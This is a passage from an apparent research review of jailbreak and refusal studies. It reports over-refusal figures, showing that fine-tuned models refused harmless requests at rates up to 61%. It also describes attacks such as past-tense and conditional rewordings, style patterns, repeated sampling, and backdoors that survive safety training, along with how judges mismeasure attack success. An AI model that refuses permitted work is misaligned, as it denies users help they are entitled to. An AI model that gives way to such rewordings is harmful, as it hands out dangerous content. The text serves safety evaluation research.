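Wang and colleagues' results show that training can matter a lot at a fixed size. A 2B MiniCPM model gave harmful answers to 18.6% of direct requests after supervised fine-tuning, while a version with further preference training did so for 45.7%. The researchers suspect that the preference data favored helpfulness and contained too few refusals. They also compared 1.5B models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The standard model had an average attack success rate of 28.9%, compared with 6.7% and 1.6% for two models whose distillation data included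 reasoning about safety.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour is stable within model families across sizes and generations, and concludes that post-training is the main influence on it. This is plausible, but the study infers it from released models. A family's behaviour can also change abruptly, as the large improvement between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 shows.

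### Changing the refusals in an 8B model

Experiments that retrain one model avoid confounding size with safety training, because the model's size stays fixed. In one such experiment, Klerings and colleagues retrained a model on refusals in varied grammatical forms, which cut ASR@10 for conditional requests from 85% to 8%. General ability barely changed. The MMLU score fell from 63.7 to 62.9, while scores for mathematics, common sense and following instructions rose slightly.

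But the rate for harmful commands worsened from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the harmless commands that still made up the rest of the training data, and note that the varied refusals had also replaced some of the refused commands.

Suppose a training set has 800 refusals and 58,000 harmless commands that the model obeys. If every refusal answers a command, there is one refused command for about every 73 obeyed. If the refusals are spread evenly over eight forms of request, including commands, only 100 of them answer commands, or one for every 580 obeyed. The model then has much weaker evidence that it should ever refuse a command.

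The exchange still lowered ASR@10 overall, from 41% to 12% averaged over the eight forms. But a command is the most obvious way to make a request, so people who know nothing about jailbreaks can exploit the remaining weakness. Adding varied refusals while keeping all the refused commands might avoid this weakness. Klerings and colleagues did not try this, though they suggest the problem might shrink with more training data.

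They also kept safety examples to 1% of the data to limit over-refusal, but none of the four ability tests measures over-refusal. The safety test used the same eight forms as the training, reworded by the same model. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in forms it has seen, but not whether training on a variety of forms would protect it against new ones.

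### Teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did measure over-refusal. They turned 50 harmful requests into 394 past-tense questions, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of those questions, and tested it on 50 other requests. They mixed the refusals with ordinary conversations in four proportions. The over-refusal column shows how often each model refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

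| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mixture contained the same 394 refusals. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 19,300 in the 2% mixture to about 900 in the 30% mixture. The model trained on fewer ordinary conversations saw fewer examples of answering, and it refused more requests of every kind.

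Raising the share from 2% to 5% cut attack success from 24% to 0% but added 16 points of over-refusal. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacks could do. The 2% mixture looks better for general use, and it beat Llama-3 8B on both measures, which had 27% attack success and 19% over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off further.

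The figures for the original model probably come from all 100 requests, because its rate under one of the other judges was 47%, which is impossible with 50 requests. Using different requests could change the original model's rate by a few percentage points, but would be very unlikely to explain a fall from 74% to 0%.

Both retraining experiments found larger effects than most comparisons of model size. The gap in success rate between commands and the worst form differed by 35 points between Gemma-2 2B and 9B, whereas training on new refusal data lowered the success rate by 77 points for conditional requests and 74 points for past-tense questions. Safety data can therefore have a very large effect at a fixed size. Size may have an additional effect, which these experiments can't rule out because each used only one model.

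### Deeper safety training and circuit breakers

Another approach changes how a model learns to refuse, without adding new wordings. Deep alignment, a remedy for shallow safety alignment, trains a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This protects the model when an attacker forces it to start its answer by complying.

Klerings and colleagues thought deep alignment might also weaken the link between grammar and refusal, but on Gemma-2 9B it narrowed the gap between commands and the worst form only from 25 to 19 points. With 100 requests, a change of 6 points could be chance. The result makes sense because deep alignment varies the answers in the training data but not the grammar of the requests.

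Circuit breakers worked as intended on harmful commands, but harmful requests in other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. The two models tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were also more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Klerings and colleagues conclude that neither deep alignment nor circuit breakers fix the problem. This is fair for deep alignment but harsh on circuit breakers, since an ordinary refusal also protects the user. The main weakness of circuit breakers is that they didn't work as their designers intended, so their protection against a new grammatical form would depend on the model's ordinary refusals.

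### Matching the style of the safety data

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, studied a similar problem with style. Many requests combine a topic with a pattern such as "create a list of". The researchers removed these patterns from 2,134 harmful requests and tested both versions on 36 models. On 32 of them, the original requests succeeded more often than the versions without the patterns. This difference did not correlate significantly with model size or release date.

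However, a bare topic is a weak baseline because it contains no instruction. A model given only "healthy snacks" instead of "Create a list of healthy snacks" may respond with a general description. Some of the difference could therefore be due to the missing instruction and have little to do with safety.

Their fine-tuning experiments are more informative. Training Llama-3.1 8B on harmless requests for lists made it more likely to answer harmful requests for lists, and training on harmless requests for poems did the same for poems. Their defence, SafeStyle, adds 50 refusals written in the same style as the new training data. They tested it with 10,000 harmless examples of each style, on three models from different families. The table shows the change in attack success rate after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

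| Model | Style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Poem | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Poem | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Legal document | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Legal document | +43.7 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

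Safety examples in the matching style prevented the damage in all three models. With ordinary safety examples, the increase for legal documents was much smaller in the larger models, as one would expect if larger models generalise better from refusals. For poems, however, the increase was greatest in the largest model. The models also come from different developers, so neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of size.

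Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle also protected models against styles absent from the training data. But they attribute the effect of style mainly to models following the requested style, not to particular syntactic triggers, so the same defence might work less well against changes of mood or tense.

### Whether scale can cover the missing wordings

Since developers cannot write refusals for every wording, refusal training has to generalise. Klerings and colleagues add that any dataset will contain some bias, so balancing its grammar may leave other accidental cues. The ability to generalise beyond the training examples could come from model size.

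The cleanest evidence that size itself matters comes from Chang and colleagues, who gave the same safety training to models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same kind of data. The models failed to refuse 78%, 70% and 49% of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, respectively. Since the larger models had no extra safety examples, they must have learned more from the ones they had.

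These rates are too high in absolute terms because the judge missed many refusals. After an audit, the researchers lowered the average for their main set of 1B models from 53% to 28%. The trend could be partly an artefact if the judge missed more refusals from the smallest models than from the larger ones. Most of the prompts were elaborate jailbreaks, and even the largest model was smaller than any in the grammar experiments.

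Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, offers a way to measure how much safety training models of different sizes need:

B(N) = a × N^α

If the effort B needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size N as B ∝ N^α, an α below 1 means that effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia classifiers and found an α of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78) for the computation needed to bring attack success below 10%. At that rate, a model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation for adversarial training. Each training example takes roughly ten times as much computation at that size, so the larger model would need about 40% as many examples.

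Howe and colleagues had likewise found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training. Another of Canale's experiments suggests that this advantage has a limit. He planted a backdoor, a trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour, in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. Safety training that included the trigger needed 128 to 256 examples to remove the behaviour, but after training without the trigger, the behaviour survived at four of the five sizes.

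With a backdoor, as with a grammatical weakness, a surface cue changes how the model behaves. But Canale inserted the backdoor deliberately, and a model may generalise less easily to an arbitrary trigger than to an ordinary conditional sentence.

Size also helped only modestly in a study of guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on restricted data and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the data excluded, including jailbreaks. Larger guard models caught more failures, but adding a detector for unfamiliar conversations helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. The best combination raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%.

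Generalisation could also come from changing when a model learns safe behaviour or where a system checks for harm. Klerings and colleagues suggest teaching safe behaviour earlier, during pretraining, when a model meets a wide range of grammatical forms. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest checking the model's answer, since usable harmful instructions look much the same however the question was phrased. Either change might help a small model as much as a large one.

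### An experiment that varies both

Researchers could separate the effects of size and safety training by training several sizes of one model family on different sets of refusals, with all other training data the same. At each size, one version would train only on refusals of requests phrased as commands. A second would train on those same refusals plus refusals of requests in other sentence forms. A third would get extra refusals of commands instead, to check that any benefit comes from variety and not from the larger number of refusals.

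None of the training sets should contain conditionals, so that the conditional requests test whether a model generalises to a form it was never trained to refuse. The invented figures below show how large the gap between commands and conditionals might be, in percentage points.

| Possible result (invented) | Small, commands only | Small, varied | Large, commands only | Large, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
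| Only the training data matters | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Size and variety each help separately | 70 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Size helps a model learn from variety | 70 | 50 | 70 | 10 |

The last result would partly reconcile the opposing views. Size would not help if the refusal training examples were all commands, but with more varied examples, a larger model would need fewer kinds to learn the general rule. The researchers would also have to measure over-refusal, because a model that refused every conditional, including harmless ones, would appear to have no gap between commands and conditionals.

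No published study appears to have run this experiment. Klerings and colleagues varied the grammar of the refusals at one model size. Chang and colleagues varied model size but kept the safety data fixed, except at 1B parameters, where they also tried a second set. Canale looked for papers that directly measured how much effort safety training takes at different sizes and found none.

The experiment would need several training runs at each size. Chang and colleagues found that one model's average rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for many models trained on the same data, and that using three pretraining runs reduced this difference to 2.0 points. When they compared two sets of pretraining data using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time. A single run would be enough to show a 77-point fall like the one for conditional requests, but not a difference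 of a few points between sizes.

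## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Even with enough training runs, researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the effect of model size from the same experiment. The result can depend on which judge they use, how many attempts they allow, whether they count useless answers and which baseline they choose.

### Three judges, three rankings

Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored their past-tense experiment with three judges. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. Llama-3 70B labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and was told to call an answer unsafe only if it contained specific details. The third judge was a rule that checked for standard refusal phrases. The table shows the attack success rates for direct requests before the arrow and for up to twenty past-tense versions after it.

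| Judge | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1% → 83% | 1% → 88% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1% → 66% | 1% → 65% |
| Refusal phrases | 34% → 80% | 13% → 73% |

When requests are rephrased in the past tense, GPT-4o looks worse than GPT-4o mini at resisting them under the first judge, about equal under the second and better under the third. With 100 requests, all three differences could be due to chance, but a study that used only one judge could have reported any of these rankings.

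The rule also counted 34% of direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successful, where the other judges counted 1%, probably because it missed refusals in unusual words. Niloy and Rahaman traced a similar error in their own study. Their rule gave success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3 8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1 8B, while their main judge, Phi-4, gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule recognised refusals only if they contained straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1 had written 49 refusals with curly ones. If the rule had recognised those 49, Llama-3.1's rate would have been 21.2%.

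The correlation between model size and vulnerability also changed sign depending on whether the threshold was "at least partly harmful" or "fully harmful". Phi-4 rated 29.1% of the seven models' answers at least partly harmful but only 2.6% fully harmful.

A judge can even be equally accurate on two models and still make one look more vulnerable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected result as

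measured ASR = t × s + f × (1 − s)

where s is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first model it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge.

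Judges seem to make more errors on some models' answers than on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on answers from four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. On a sample in which half the answers were harmful, one judge correctly labeled 45% of an 8B Llama model's answers to direct requests and 58% of a 27B Gemma model's.

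The paper concludes that judges do little better than a coin flip, but this applies only to difficult cases. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. Even so, they considered just 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text attaches this percentage to the harmless answers by mistake.)

Judges can also miss harmful answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers the judge flags. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65. A classifier trained for the task had recall of 0.97, but about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless.

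Adding one refusal sentence before a harmful answer changed the chat-model judges' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. If larger models more often begin a harmful answer with a warning, such judges could make them look safer than they are.

Klerings and colleagues checked 120 of their classifier's verdicts by hand, which is only seven or eight for each of the sixteen models. That is too few to show whether the classifier missed more harm in small models or large ones.

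### Repeated attempts

If each attempt on a request has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows how this changes the difference between models.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 100% |

The 4-point difference between the first two rows grows to about 30 points after ten attempts, while the 45-point difference between the last two rows almost disappears after a hundred. More attempts can therefore exaggerate a difference between two model sizes or hide it.

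Real requests differ in difficulty, so the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. On GPT-4o, for example, all twenty past-tense attempts failed for 12 of the 100 requests.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests. Success on each request followed the formula, but the average success rate across all requests rose more slowly because a few requests had a tiny chance of success.

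Two models with the same attack success rate (ASR) after one attempt can differ greatly after several. Suppose each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success on one model, while on another a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both models have an ASR of 20% after one attempt. After ten, the first model's ASR is 89% and the second's is still 20%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived an approximation for large numbers of attempts:

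1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^−b

The left side is the share of requests for which all k attempts fail. C and b depend on the attack, the model and the judge, and b is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If b is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces this share to about 40% of its previous value.

In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals succeeded less often than a trained attack on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 92.6% for the random changes and 75.2% for the trained attack. When one judge scored the results, the random changes succeeded less often on GPT-4.1-mini than on Llama-3.1 8B (92.6% against 97.6%), but with another judge the rates were about equal (88.6% against 88.0%).

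The number of attempts also affects the grammar results. On Gemma-2 2B, Klerings and colleagues found a gap of 24 points between commands and the worst form when they took one answer to each request, and 60 points when they took ten. They also generated the single answers from the model's most likely words instead of by random sampling. Gaps on small and large models can therefore be compared only if they were measured the same way.

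A fair comparison gives direct requests as many attempts as reworded ones. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2 7B 160 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak and sampled fifty answers to each, with the sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. Klerings and colleagues sampled commands ten times, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no repeated attempts for direct requests. The fairest measure of how well past-tense rewording works on GPT-4o is therefore the rise in success rate from 1% to 57% at the first attempt, rather than the rise to 88% after twenty.

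### The jailbreak tax

A model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that doesn't work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they are jailbroken. Harmful instructions are difficult to grade, so the researchers mainly made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether they were right. They define the tax as

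tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The original accuracy is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse the questions. The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it.

The largest tax, meaning the share of a model's accuracy lost under a jailbreak, was 92%. Repeated rewriting of the prompt by another model (PAIR) imposed a tax of up to 91% on Llama-3.1 70B, which originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. At that rate, only about 8% of the answers PAIR obtained would be right. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance barely reduced accuracy. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks obtained answers more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

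For most attacks, the tax was about as high on a 405B Llama model as on the 8B and 70B models. But an equal tax leaves the larger model more useful, because it starts from a higher accuracy. The 8B model originally answered 69.5% of the biology questions correctly, and the 405B model 82.8%. A tax of 50% would halve these scores, to about 35% and 41%.

In Claude models, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks caused a smaller performance loss in more capable models, partly because most of the jailbreaks were encodings that weaker models often couldn't decode. For the other jailbreaks, the loss fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, then stayed below 10% in more capable models.

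Neither study tested a change of mood or tense. Such changes probably reduce answer quality very little, since the model has nothing to decode, but small models may still give poor answers because they know less. Suppose a small model complies with 60% of harmful requests and 20% of its answers would work, while a large model complies with 30% and 90% of its answers would work. Measured by compliance, the attack succeeds twice as often on the small model, but the attacker gets working answers to 12% of requests from the small model and 27% from the large one.

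Compliance can also be harmless, as when OpenAI's o1 models gave general advice about an article instead of writing it. A rule that checks only for refusal phrases counts this as a successful jailbreak, but the classifier that Klerings and colleagues used requires an answer to be both compliant and harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses human labels that can count instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice, provided the model tried to help. That standard suits a study of refusals, but it is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains.

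### Rate, rise or ratio

The past-tense results also show how much the baseline matters. The table uses the refusal-phrase rule, which gave the most varied baselines. The last column is the rise in success rate divided by the share of direct requests that failed, which measures how much of each model's original resistance the attack removed.

| Model | Direct | Past tense | Rise | Ratio | Resistance removed |
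|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 61% | 53 points | 7.6 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 73% | 60 points | 5.6 | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 80% | 46 points | 2.4 | 70% |

GPT-4o mini has the highest success rate, GPT-4o the largest rise and Claude-3.5 Sonnet the largest ratio. GPT-4o looks more resistant than GPT-4o mini by final rate, less resistant by rise and almost the same by the measure in the last column. The rule's errors probably inflate some of these baselines, but real differences in baseline would make the measures disagree in the same way.

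Ratios are the least reliable of these measures when few direct requests succeed. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ratio for GPT-4o was 88, and one more successful direct request would have halved it. The ratio is undefined for the four models on which no direct request succeeded. A rise in percentage points is more stable but is capped, since a model that answers 34% of direct requests can't rise by more than 66 points.

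The final rate is the best measure of how exposed a model is, and the rise is a better measure of how much the grammar contributed. Howe and colleagues dealt with unequal baselines by attacking each model only on requests it had refused. The drawback is that each model then faces a different set of requests. Shaib and colleagues' tests of finished models have the same problem, because the in-domain group depends on which items each model answered correctly.

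### Whether the reworded request asks for the same thing

Rewording a command as a past-tense question may make the request milder. If "Write a leaflet that persuades people to repair their bicycles" becomes "How did people persuade others to repair their bicycles?", a good answer is a description rather than a leaflet, and it need not contain anything persuasive.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave their rewriting model an example that makes this kind of change, and they let the model depart from its examples. Generating up to twenty versions of each request also raises the chance that at least one is mild enough for the target to answer. The judge should reject a mild answer because it compares answers with the original request, but a lenient judge may not. This may be one reason GPT-4, as judge, found more successes than Llama-3 70B, which had to look for specific details.

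Klerings and colleagues told their rewriting model to preserve the meaning, but they checked the results by hand only for grammar and the intended form, and they describe no separate check of meaning. All sixteen models received the same wordings, so a shift in meaning would not automatically favour one size. It could still affect the comparison if larger models are better at noticing when a new wording allows a milder reading, because a harmless answer to that reading is not a failure.

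Some of the original requests in jailbreak studies may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 requests they had sent to Llama-2 and found that one asked only for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. A model that answers such requests may apply the policy more accurately than one that refuses them.

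Researchers could measure shifts in meaning by giving each model harmless requests in all eight forms and checking which steps the answers contain. If a model answers "Describe how to repair a bicycle tyre" with complete instructions but the conditional version with only general remarks, the change of form has changed how it interprets the request. Its answers to harmful conditional requests would probably be less useful too.

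### What a comparison of sizes should report

Some of these problems can be corrected after the experiment if researchers publish enough detail. Gao recommends measuring a judge's precision and recall against human labels and correcting the success rate for precision. This removes false alarms but does not restore the harmful answers that the judge missed. Correcting for both gives

true ASR = measured ASR × precision / recall

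Correcting for the precision and recall of Gao's trained classifier changes a measured rate of 50% to about 43%. For a chat-model judge with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, the same correction changes a measured rate of 10% to 30%. This correction works for single attempts. With repeated attempts, one false alarm can make a whole request count as a success, so researchers have to apply the correction to individual answers before combining them.

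Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are, which can vary with model size. Researchers therefore need human labels for each model, including some for answers that the judge classified as harmless. Even with 100 harmful answers labelled for each model, an estimated recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Besides the judge's errors and any differences in training between the models, a comparison of sizes should report:

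- the result of every attempt on every request, with equal numbers of attempts for direct and reworded versions, so that readers can calculate the rate, the rise and the effect of more attempts
- how many answers were refusals, misunderstandings, harmless replies or harmful replies, and how many of the harmful ones would be useful
- how often people who compared the original and reworded requests thought they asked for the same thing.
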